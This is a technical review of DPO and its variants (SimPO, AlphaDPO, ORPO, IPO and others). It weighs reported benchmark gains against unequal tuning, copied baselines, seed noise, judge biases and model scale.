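In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that AlphaDPO beat DPO by 3.0 to 12.0 points and SimPO by 1.0 to 3.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, across four combinations of model and data. Xiao and colleagues reported that SimPER beat DPO by 7.0 to 11.0 points and SimPO by 0.9 to 5.7 points.

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) breaks each response into a small graph of claims and the links between them. A verifier checks the claims, and the results adjust the preference pair's margin and weight in the loss. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.7% with DPO to 62.8% with TUR-DPO, and scores on five other tasks rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points.

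Most of that gain comes from the added information. When Abas and colleagues kept the new weights but removed the margin adjustment, GSM8K accuracy fell to 58.9%, almost the same as DPO's. Variants that changed only the loss also scored close to DPO in their tests, with 58.7% for KTO, 58.9% for IPO, 59.4% for ORPO and 60.1% for SimPO.

SLIME's results depend on the benchmark. Afanasyev and Iov report consistent improvements over DPO, and SLIME scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench with all three models. On Arena-Hard, SLIME scored 9.7% with Llama-3.2-3B, below DPO's 11.1%, and its leads of 0.8 and 1.3 points with the other two models are within the margin of error. The base Qwen3-4B model scored 5.95 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 5.93 it scored after training with SLIME.

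| Method and source | Largest model (parameters) | Repeat seeds | Tuning of the DPO baseline | Main benchmarks | Reported gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, Meng and colleagues | 9 billion | none reported | 3 values of β, 4 learning rates | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | 3.8 to 6.4 points; 0.2 to 7.5 points |
| AlphaDPO, Wu and colleagues | 9 billion | none reported | 3 values of β, 4 learning rates | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | 3.0 to 12.0 points; 1.8 to 8.1 points |
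| SimPER, Xiao and colleagues | 8 billion | none reported | same search described, but scores match the SimPO paper's | AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | 7.0 to 11.0 points; 0 to 0.2 out of 10 |
| TUR-DPO, Abas and colleagues | 8 billion | three | same SFT model | GSM8K and five other tasks | 4.1 points; 2.4 to 3.6 points |
| SLIME, Afanasyev and Iov | 4 billion | none, seed fixed at 0 | none, β = 0.1 throughout | MT-Bench, Arena-Hard | 0.6 to 1.0 out of 10; −1.4 to +1.3 points |

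None of these papers tests a model above 9 billion parameters. Abas and colleagues leave models of 13 to 70 billion parameters and above to future work. They expect TUR-DPO to carry over to them because the computation needed to build and check its graphs depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model. But this is no reason to expect the same gain in larger models.

### Unequal tuning and borrowed baselines

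Meng and colleagues warn that earlier papers may have underestimated how much tuning matters, and they tuned every method they tested. However, they searched three loss settings for DPO and 12 for SimPO, each with four learning rates. If they ran every combination, they did 12 DPO runs and 48 SimPO runs. If all settings were equally good and scores varied independently by 1.4 points, luck would put the best of 48 runs less than one point above the best of 12 on average. A wider search helps more when the settings differ in quality, as SimPO's do. For Llama-3-8B after SFT, however, they favoured DPO by picking the sampling temperature that suited it and using that temperature for every method.

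The AlphaDPO paper lists a search over 24 loss settings for AlphaDPO and three for DPO. Wu and colleagues' final values of γ (0.15, 0.4 and 0.6) are not among the three they list, so the actual search was probably wider. SimPER's loss has no hyperparameters to tune, so its gains cannot come from a larger search than DPO's.

SimPER's comparison has a different weakness. Xiao and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline thoroughly, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO and five other methods match the SimPO paper's to the decimal, including a CPO score that the SimPO paper's appendix contradicts. They probably copied the scores instead of running the baselines again. At least one copying error lowers DPO's score. For Mistral 7B Instruct on GSM8K, they give DPO 35.25%, which is the SimPO paper's score for SimPO. That paper's score for DPO is 40.33%, slightly above SimPER's 40.11%.

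Copying DPO scores from another paper is risky because they vary between research groups. Wu and colleagues used the SimPO paper's training data and the same three values of β, but their DPO version of Mistral 7B Instruct scored 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 26.8% in the SimPO paper. Their starting model had scored slightly higher, so DPO added only 1.3 points, compared with 9.7 in the SimPO paper. Measured against the SimPO paper's DPO score, AlphaDPO's largest gain would fall from 12.0 points to 5.5. For the two models trained on better labels, Wu and colleagues' DPO scores were 2.6 and 3.7 points higher than the SimPO paper's. They give updates to the Llama and Mistral models as a reason for rerunning SimPO, and these updates may explain part of the difference.

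SLIME's baselines are the weakest of the five. Afanasyev and Iov compared each method at a single setting, trained mostly through small add-on matrices, and ran everything with one seed. Their SimPO version of Gemma3-4B scored 0.7% on Arena-Hard, against 7.6% before preference training, which suggests a failed run more than a fair test of the loss. SLIME may also have benefited from having a setting chosen by its test score. Afanasyev and Iov tried five increasing values of one exponent, which scored 5.70, 5.86, 5.76, 6.15 and 5.66 on MT-Bench, and the main comparison uses the value that scored 6.15. The scores on either side of that value show no pattern, which suggests that part of its lead is noise.

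### Benchmarks and judges that mislead

SLIME's clearest gains are on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. Meng and colleagues found that it barely separates the methods. The SimPER paper has no Arena-Hard results, although SimPO's lead over DPO had been least stable on that benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, AlphaDPO's advantage over DPO depends on length control in three of the four combinations of model and data. Without it, the two methods' win rates are equal in one case, 0.3 points apart in another, and 0.8 points in DPO's favour with Gemma. Wu and colleagues also found that the best settings differ between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so a developer who tunes for one may get worse results on the other.

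A judge's bias towards certain formatting is harder to remove than its bias towards length. Arena-Hard's style-controlled scores correct for length and for features such as lists and bold text. In the AlphaDPO tests, switching Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the better labels raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 40.2% to 51.9% and its ordinary Arena-Hard score from 31.2% to 33.9%, but its style-controlled score fell from 31.9% to 26.1%. SimPO and AlphaDPO showed the same pattern. The new labels evidently trained the models to write in a style that the judge scores highly, and length control did not correct for it.

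Judges can also fail completely. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. The reply contains no answer, only text designed to confuse the judge about which response it is grading. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 83.0% on Arena-Hard, higher than any trained model in the papers above. Preference training does not produce such an attack by itself, so this does not mean that SimPO or AlphaDPO cheated. But a high win rate is not proof of good answers, especially when training rewards whatever a similar judge prefers. GPT-4 supplied the original UltraFeedback labels, and a closely related model judges both benchmarks.

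### Repeated gains and human votes

The best evidence for SimPO comes from Wu and colleagues, who introduced a competing method, AlphaDPO. They found that SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four combinations of model and data, by 2.0 to 9.9 points. It also beat DPO on style-controlled Arena-Hard each time, by 1.1 to 6.7 points. On ordinary Arena-Hard, it was 0.3 and 1.0 points behind DPO for the two models trained on better labels. The same paper reports that AlphaDPO beat DPO by 2.2 to 8.3 points on the style-controlled score, but this evidence comes only from the method's inventors.

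Agreement across base models makes a lucky run a less likely explanation for the gains, but it does not rule out a shared bias, because most of these results come from the same prompts, the same judge and unequal searches. Later tests of SimPO with other training data or settings have been less favourable. It led DPO by 1.4 points on GSM8K in the TUR-DPO paper and lost comparisons in the SLIME paper.

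Few papers report human ratings, which could settle part of the question. Abas and colleagues asked two raters to judge 200 items per task. Raters preferred TUR-DPO's dialogue answers to a strong model's 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for DPO, and its summaries 64.1% of the time, compared with 60.5%. These differences agree with the automatic results but are too small to confirm them, because with 200 items each percentage has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

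The largest human test involved the SimPO version of Gemma-2-9B-it. Meng and colleagues entered it in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In September 2024 it ranked 25th, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The original Gemma model had ranked 36th. Users therefore preferred the SimPO version to the original, but they did not vote on the DPO version. On the automatic tests, DPO had improved the original model's score by 16.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 18.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 21.3 and 18.3 for SimPO.

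## Independent comparisons on models of up to 14 billion parameters

Researchers who invented none of the competing losses have less reason to favour one, and some have tuned every loss with similar care. In their comparisons, DPO usually scores within a few points of the best offline variant, and no variant beats it consistently. Some rankings conflict. For example, SimPO ranked last of 20 losses in one experiment and first of five methods in another by the same researcher. Differences in settings and scoring, along with chance, explain most of these conflicts.

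### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses using the same starting models and data. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, while APO-Zero, Cal-DPO, noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) are pointwise. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 example dialogues, and then trained it on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For most losses, they tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates.

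ORPO and ASFT normally have neither a separate SFT stage nor a β to scale the score. Gorbatovski and colleagues added both and removed the SFT (NLL) term from the loss. In a preliminary test on UltraFeedback alone, one-stage ORPO scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. With a separate SFT stage and no SFT term in the loss, it scored 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the SFT term after the separate stage gave only 13.4%. In the main experiment, tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. The ORPO results below therefore come from a modified loss without the SFT term, which protected the chosen response in the original.

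The table gives the main results. The first three score columns are win rates in per cent. The language model Kimi K2.5 assigned the MT-Bench scores, which are out of 10.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 10.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
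| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO, modified | pairwise | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

No variant leads DPO by more than 1.4 points on the length-controlled score. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points, so a lead of that size could be due to chance. ORPO's lead on the raw win rate is larger, at 4.9 points, but most of it disappears under length control, which suggests that it came from longer answers.

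SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison. Meng and colleagues reported a lead of 3.8 points with Llama-3-8B and the same two datasets. The base models differ slightly, and Meng and colleagues tried three values of DPO's β, while Gorbatovski and colleagues tried six, from 0.001 to 0.1. The best of the six was 0.003, about a thirtieth of the original default.

The pairwise losses beat the pointwise ones in every column. On average they lead by 5.1 points on the length-controlled score, 7.4 on the raw one, 4.9 on Arena-Hard and 0.25 on MT-Bench. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the grouping could be a coincidence. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into a first and a second group of four, and the actual division gave the largest lead on each measure, so p = 1/70 = 0.014, the lowest value this test can give. The p-value therefore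 shows that the two groups separate completely, but a larger gap would not have lowered it. The four measures are also not independent confirmations, since they all score the same eight models.

The pointwise losses had a wider search than DPO or SimPO, so unequal tuning does not explain the gap. Judging by the grids, each pointwise loss had 24 to 36 runs, while DPO had 18 and SimPO only seven. However, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate on the grid, so a lower one might have helped them.

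The table also shows only the best run for each loss, which favours losses whose results vary widely. When each loss is averaged over its three best settings, ORPO falls to 25.7% on the length-controlled score, below DPO's 26.2%, while IPO and SimPO both score about 27%. Every pairwise loss still averages higher than every pointwise loss.

With Llama 3.2 3B, the pairwise and pointwise losses are much closer. The pairwise losses lead by 0.5 points on the length-controlled score (p = 0.057) and by almost nothing on MT-Bench (p = 0.44). On the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, every pairwise loss again beats every pointwise loss, which gives p = 0.014, but the average leads are only 1.5 and 1.4 points. So the advantage at this size is small and inconsistent. When the same model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries,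 while ASFT won 87% and the SFT model only 36%.

The SFT stage mattered more than any of these differences. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the preference training with models fine-tuned on between 1% and 100% of the UltraChat dialogues. Increasing the share from 3% to 5% more than doubled the final AlpacaEval 2 score, and 10% gave results nearly as good as the full dataset.

### Mathematics without a judge

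Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the losses on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, so no language model has to judge the writing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions. They added AlphaPO's score to the comparison, in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The table shows average percentage accuracy over six tests.

| Loss | Type | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
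|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| ORPO, modified | pairwise | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| AlphaPO's score | pairwise | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| AlphaPO's score | pointwise | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28.4 | 30.8 |

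DPO scored highest at both sizes, tying with ORPO at 14 billion parameters. SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points at each size, despite a wide search over β and γ. At 14 billion parameters, about 70% of SimPO's deficit came from one test, Minerva, on which it scored 18.2% and DPO scored 23.7%. The two methods scored almost the same on MATH500 and AMC23.

The pairwise advantage appears here too, but it is smaller than in chat. The groups overlap at 7 billion parameters and separate at 14 billion. The two AlphaPO rows provide the cleanest evidence because they use the same score and differ only in where it enters the loss. The pairwise version is ahead by 0.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.4 at 14 billion. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated this test with a score based on a different measure of divergence from the reference model, and the pairwise version again led, by 0.3 points at 7 billion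 and 0.9 at 14 billion.

### Average scores that differ between prompts

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pairwise advantage to what they call prompt-specific bias. A model may give high scores to all the responses to one prompt and low scores to all the responses to another, but this difference is irrelevant to which response to a given prompt is better.

Suppose the chosen response to a prompt has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1, with β = 1. A pairwise loss of DPO's form depends only on the difference between the scores, so it equals −log σ(2) = 0.13. ASFT's pointwise loss is −log σ(3) − log σ(−1) = 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss remains 0.13, but ASFT's drops to 0.63. A pointwise loss thus rewards the model for moving the pair's average score, even though the order of the two scores and the gap between them stay the same.

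Adding a small constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes the loss, to first order, in proportion to the sum of its derivatives with respect to those scores. In a pairwise loss, each pair contributes two equal and opposite derivatives, so the sum is always zero, whereas in a pointwise loss it generally is not. The proof assumes that scores can move freely, but a real model can change them only through shared parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that a model with limited capacity trained on a pointwise loss uses some of that capacity to correct average scores, at the expense of ranking.

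A test of the idea used very small networks with one to eight hidden units. Each artificial prompt and response was a single number, and in one condition half of the prompts had 0.9 added to the scores of both responses. All losses ranked responses equally well without this bias. When it was present, the pointwise losses reduced the bias in the learned scores more than the pairwise losses did, but the pairwise losses ranked responses more accurately at three hidden units. The ranking results overlapped at one unit, and all losses did equally well above four. In the trained Llama 3.1 8B models, the pairwise losses also left more prompt-specific bias in the scores, as expected from the explanation. The measurements on the 3-billion-parameter models were mixed.

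This account's weakness is that it can fit almost any pattern. A model that is too small for the task should show no gap, a medium-sized one should show a gap, and a large one should again show none. Gorbatovski and colleagues match the 3-billion-parameter chat model to the first case, the 8-billion one to the second and the Reddit summaries to the third, but only after seeing the results. The theory does not predict the sizes at which the gap should appear or disappear. If the account is right, the gap could disappear again in much larger models, but they tested none above 14 billion parameters.

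The results also complicate the case for the stabilising variants. Unlike the DPO loss, the Cal-DPO and APO-Zero losses change when the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount, yet both methods scored about 3.6 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Evidently, either likelihood displacement was not what limited DPO in these runs, or the harm from correcting it outweighed the benefit.

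### Twenty losses at 1.5 billion parameters

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct separately with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. Li built the preference pairs from the model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and measured accuracy on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. The code for model loading, data and optimisation was the same for every loss.

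The following selection includes the best and the worst results. The p-values compare each variant with DPO.

| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
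| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| APO | 48.1 | 2.7 | −1.7 | 0.32 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, at least one p-value below 0.05 is likely to occur by chance. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and gives a threshold of 0.0026. Only SimPO's p-value fell below it, and SimPO performed worse than DPO. Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

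The data do not support such a strong conclusion, because five seeds can detect only large gains. If two losses both have DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points, the standard error of the difference between their means is 2.27 × √(2/5), or 1.44 points. With so few runs, a p-value of 0.0026 requires a difference of about 4.3 standard errors, so a variant would have to beat DPO by roughly 6 points to reach that threshold. A variant with a true gain of 6 points would reach it only about half the time, and an 80% chance would require a true gain of between 7 and 8 points.

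Li puts the detectable gain at 1.0 point, which is smaller than the standard error. At DPO's level of noise, detecting a gain that small would take about 150 runs with each loss function, compared with about 12 for a gain of 4 points.

It is therefore unclear whether ORPO's lead of 4.1 points is real. Without the correction, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The true gain is probably in the lower part of that range, because ORPO is the best of 19 candidates and the best result is usually partly due to luck. DPO-Positive's lead is equally uncertain.

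If ORPO's gain is real, much of it may come from its SFT term, which trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. In a separate comparison at the same model size, SFT on correct solutions scored 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. Imitation may work well here because correct solutions to school mathematics problems are good examples, unlike some of the chosen responses in chat datasets.

The noise estimates also need caution. Li discovered that a fault in the handling of seeds had made many training runs identical, and repeated some of the runs. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points across the five runs of the large experiment but 0.61 across three later runs. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions ended training at exactly the same value for all five seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the accuracy of every loss function varies between seeds even though the models answered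 without random sampling.

### SimPO's unusual settings

SimPO's poor result is weak evidence of how it performs with the settings developers normally use. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, so a pair's weight fell to one half at a gap (γ/β) of 5 nats per token. After tuning, Meng and colleagues had used gaps between 0.12 and 0.80, and most other experiments use 0.3 to 0.5.

A gap of 5 nats means that the typical token of the chosen response must be 148 times as likely as that of the rejected one. If the chosen tokens have a typical probability of 90%, the rejected ones must fall to 0.6%. Two solutions to the same problem share most of their vocabulary and many of their steps, so a gap this large is almost impossible to reach without damaging the model.

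The low β also gives most pairs similar weights. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.62, and a pair that the model already separates by 1 nat per token has a weight of 0.60, so training continues to update on nearly every pair at almost full strength. The updates nearly stop only at a gap of about 56 nats per token. In *ECHO*, the study of collapsing models, that gap was 3 for SimPO at ordinary settings and 42 for the loss behind most of the collapses. Li's SimPO model at 1.5 billion parameters still improved on its starting point, from 31% to 38%, so it had not collapsed.

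Li writes that each variant ran at its published default settings, but the settings differ from those Meng and colleagues published. Li also had little compute for tuning. The whole study, with about 240 training runs, took roughly 235 GPU-hours, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days.

### The ranking reversal between 3 and 7 billion parameters

Li also compared a few methods at four model sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at the three smaller sizes. At 7 billion it came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%), KTO (80.2%) and SFT (76.4%). Li calls this a complete ranking inversion and attributes it to scale. If that were right, experiments on small models would be a poor guide to larger ones.

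The reversal depends heavily on the marking method. The scores above use strict matching, which counts an answer only if it is in the required format. Li also reports scores from flexible matching, which accepts a number in other formats. The table compares the two sets of scores for single runs, in per cent.

| Method | 3 billion, strict | 3 billion, flexible | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
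|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible matching, SimPO is behind DPO at both sizes, by 2.3 and 4.0 points respectively. At 7 billion parameters it ranks fourth of the five methods, also behind IPO (83.1%) and KTO (82.5%). SFT still drops from first to last, so part of the ranking changes under either kind of matching, but SimPO rises from worst to best only under strict matching.

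Formatting also distorts the results at 3 billion parameters, where the strict scores mostly measure whether a model follows the answer format. Before preference training, the model of this size scored 10.7% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible matching. All three methods in the table lowered the flexible score by about 20 points.

Li accepts that format compliance contributes to the reversal and suggests that training without a reference model helps a model to learn formatting. Another possible explanation is that SimPO's advantage partly reflects which flaws the strict marker does not penalise. SimPO's strict score at 7 billion parameters is 4.9 points higher than its flexible one, which can happen if a model gives the right answer in the right format and then continues writing, so that the flexible marker takes a later number as the answer. Deciding between these explanations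 would require looking at the answers.

Chance could also account for SimPO's lead over DPO. The lead of 2.0 points is 26 of the 1,319 test problems. At this level of accuracy, the difference has a standard error of up to 1.4 points from the limited number of problems alone, and variation between training runs would add to it. Each result is effectively a single run, because the fault in the seed handling made the two seeds Li ran for some methods at this size identical, and the later repeats covered only the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models.

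Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models through LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that leave the original parameters fixed, but trained the smaller models in full. To check whether this mattered, Li repeated three methods with LoRA at 3 billion parameters. SimPO scored the same as with full training, and the scores of SFT and DPO changed by at most 1.6 points. LoRA is therefore an unlikely cause, though it could still have an effect that appears only in the larger model.

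The differences did not carry over to other tests, because training on school mathematics had changed little else. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder problems, and 0.47 points on average over three tests of general reasoning.

### How quickly results worsen away from the best settings

A developer who can do only a few training runs may care more about a loss's typical score than its best one. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* addresses this by training Phi-3 Medium, a model of 14 billion parameters, on safety and helpfulness data with DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO. The runs covered a grid of settings and took about 86,000 GPU-hours. A reward model then scored answers to prompts from a different dataset.

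At their best settings, DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO performed similarly. DPO's answers beat the SFT model's 60.7% of the time, and SimPO's win rate was about 3 percentage points higher. In a direct comparison of the best models, SimPO won 51.1% of the time and DPO 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's, and length-normalised DPO's were 16% shorter.

SimPO's lead over DPO widened when the comparison used the run at the 75th percentile for each loss instead of the best run, with DPO's win rate against SimPO falling to 44.3%. Many DPO runs barely improved on the SFT model. The study therefore recommends SimPO as a starting point, with β between 1.0 and 1.5 and γ around 1.2, which corresponds to a required gap of 0.8 to 1.2 nats per token.

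The choice of grid accounts for some of this difference. The DPO runs covered values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, a 50-fold range, while SimPO's β varied only from 1.0 to 2.5. A wider range includes more poor settings. The learning rates ranged from 1 to 20 millionths, starting at the highest value that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried in preference training. In their runs, by contrast, losses with a reference model were generally less likely to deteriorate as the ratio of learning rate to β changed.

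The training data concern safety, but the study reports reward scores, not how often the model refused harmful requests or harmless ones. Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can sharply reduce refusals even when every training pair favours refusing, and an average reward over mixed prompts could hide such a change.

### Why the rankings clash

SimPO's results against DPO show how much the settings matter. The table lists them, including the ablation from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which DPO averaged 63.4 and SimPO 62.4. Differences are in percentage points, and positive numbers favour SimPO.

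| Source | Model and test | Required gap γ/β (nats per token) | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 with length control | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, six mathematics tests | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, six mathematics tests | 0.05 | −1.3 |
| *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* | Phi-3 Medium, win rate against the SFT model | about 0.8 to 1.2 | +3.0 |
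| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | average score in an ablation | 0.3 or 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Li | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 5 | −11.5 |
| Li | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, strict | 5 | +2.0 |
| Li | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, flexible | 5 | −4.0 |

With a required gap of 1.2 nats or less, SimPO scores between 1.3 points below DPO and 3.0 points above it. The results that favour SimPO come from a judge or reward model, while those from mathematics tests with ordinary settings favour DPO. This fits the inventors' own papers, where SimPO's gains were clearest on AlpacaEval 2.

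ORPO's rank depends mainly on the surrounding procedure. The modified version was among the best losses in the experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, and the original did well in Li's. But *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three small chat models, and ORPO reduced the MT-Bench score of Llama-3.2-3B from 6.33 to 2.12 and that of Qwen3-4B from 7.35 to 5.41. On SmolLM3-3B it scored 4.70, the same as DPO. A drop of 4 points on a 10-point scale suggests a failed run or unsuitable settings more than a general property of the loss.

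The other methods scored similarly in the same experiment. DPO scored 4.70, 6.45 and 7.39 on the three models, and SimPO scored 4.59, 6.62 and 7.33, ahead only on the second. MT-Bench has too few questions to resolve such small differences. Sinha and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to distinguish chosen from rejected responses using the model's internal activations. DPO reduced the classifiers' accuracy on Llama and Qwen, while SimPO left it nearly unchanged. This internal difference was not clearly reflected in the quality of the answers.

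A loss can also change rank with the task, as IPO did in one large comparison. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters in more than 3,500 training runs, trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. On Reddit summaries, DPO and IPO each beat the SFT model 69% of the time, as scored by a 7-billion-parameter judge. On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO again won 69%, but IPO won only 51%. With 200 prompts per comparison, the 18-point difference has a standard error of about 5, so chance variation in the prompts is unlikely to explain it. KTO won 57% on summaries and 59% on dialogue.

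These figures do not apply directly to offline training, because Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which collected new preferences during training. They also tested neither SimPO nor ORPO. Their judge was right only about 70% of the time, and some models earned high rewards while repeating the same word fragment. Even so, DPO was among the strongest methods on both tasks, as it was in the offline mathematics experiments.

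In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest set of tests, evaluating DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks. They found that preference training improved mathematical problem-solving but did little for complex reasoning, and that starting from an instruction-tuned model made answers more truthful. Training on smaller subsets of the preference data often gave nearly the best performance. Li points out that they did not repeat runs with different seeds or correct for multiple comparisons, so small differences in their results are weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

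## Comparisons made while building large models

Teams that build large models must choose a loss, which gives them a practical reason to compare the options. Some of their comparisons also use far larger models than those in the previous sections. But training runs at this size are expensive, and most teams either compare losses on a smaller model or change the loss together with the data and settings. Only one of the cases below compares DPO with a variant at 70 billion parameters on the same preference pairs. In that comparison, adding an NLL term greatly improved performance in mathematics.

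| Model | Objectives | Size at which the team compared them | Size at which it used the result | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | DPO with and without an NLL term | 70 billion | 70 billion | possibly the amount of tuning |
| Llama 3.1 | DPO with an NLL term and masked formatting tokens | not stated | up to 405 billion | no scores to compare |
| Tülu 3 | DPO, length-normalised DPO, SimPO and PPO | probably 8 billion | 8, 70 and almost certainly 405 billion | passes over the data, batch size, number of runs |
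| Nemotron-4 | DPO, then reward-aware preference optimisation | 340 billion | 340 billion | data, filtering, starting model, settings |
| Instella-MoE | DPO with and without load balancing | 16 billion (2.8 billion per token) | the same | none, and the preference loss stayed the same |

### An NLL term at 70 billion parameters

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on problems whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. The researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 preference pairs. They built similar datasets for MATH and for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

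Their loss adds the averaged NLL term to the DPO loss, with α = 1. They also trained the model on the same pairs with plain DPO, and on the chosen solutions alone with SFT. The table shows accuracy in per cent after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
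| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The NLL term added 11.3 points to DPO's score on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. The standard errors from the limited number of test problems are about 1.8 and 0.7 points, so the choice of problems cannot explain these gains. The 2.0-point gain on ARC-Challenge had a standard error of 1.5 and could be due to chance.

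On GSM8K, the combined loss beat SFT alone by 7.9 points, and running SFT before DPO did not help, so the benefit did not come only from adding some SFT. The log-probabilities may explain why. Plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, and SFT made both the chosen and rejected solutions more likely. Only the combined loss made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

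The results on MATH fit this explanation less well. SFT alone provided most of the gain there, and DPO failed to improve accuracy even though the chosen solutions did not become less likely. Preventing displacement is therefore probably not the only way the NLL term helps. Imitating correct solutions is useful in itself. On GSM8K, SFT on them beat DPO by 3.4 points here, and it also beat DPO in Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers have observed few other patterns at both ends of such a wide range of model sizes.

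The comparison holds the starting model and the preference pairs fixed, so it isolates the effect of the loss better than any other case in this section. Its main weakness is that Pang and colleagues tried four values of α and four of β for the combined loss but describe no separate search for plain DPO. They also report only one training run for each method. Better tuning of plain DPO might have narrowed the gap on GSM8K, though 11 points is a lot to recover through tuning.

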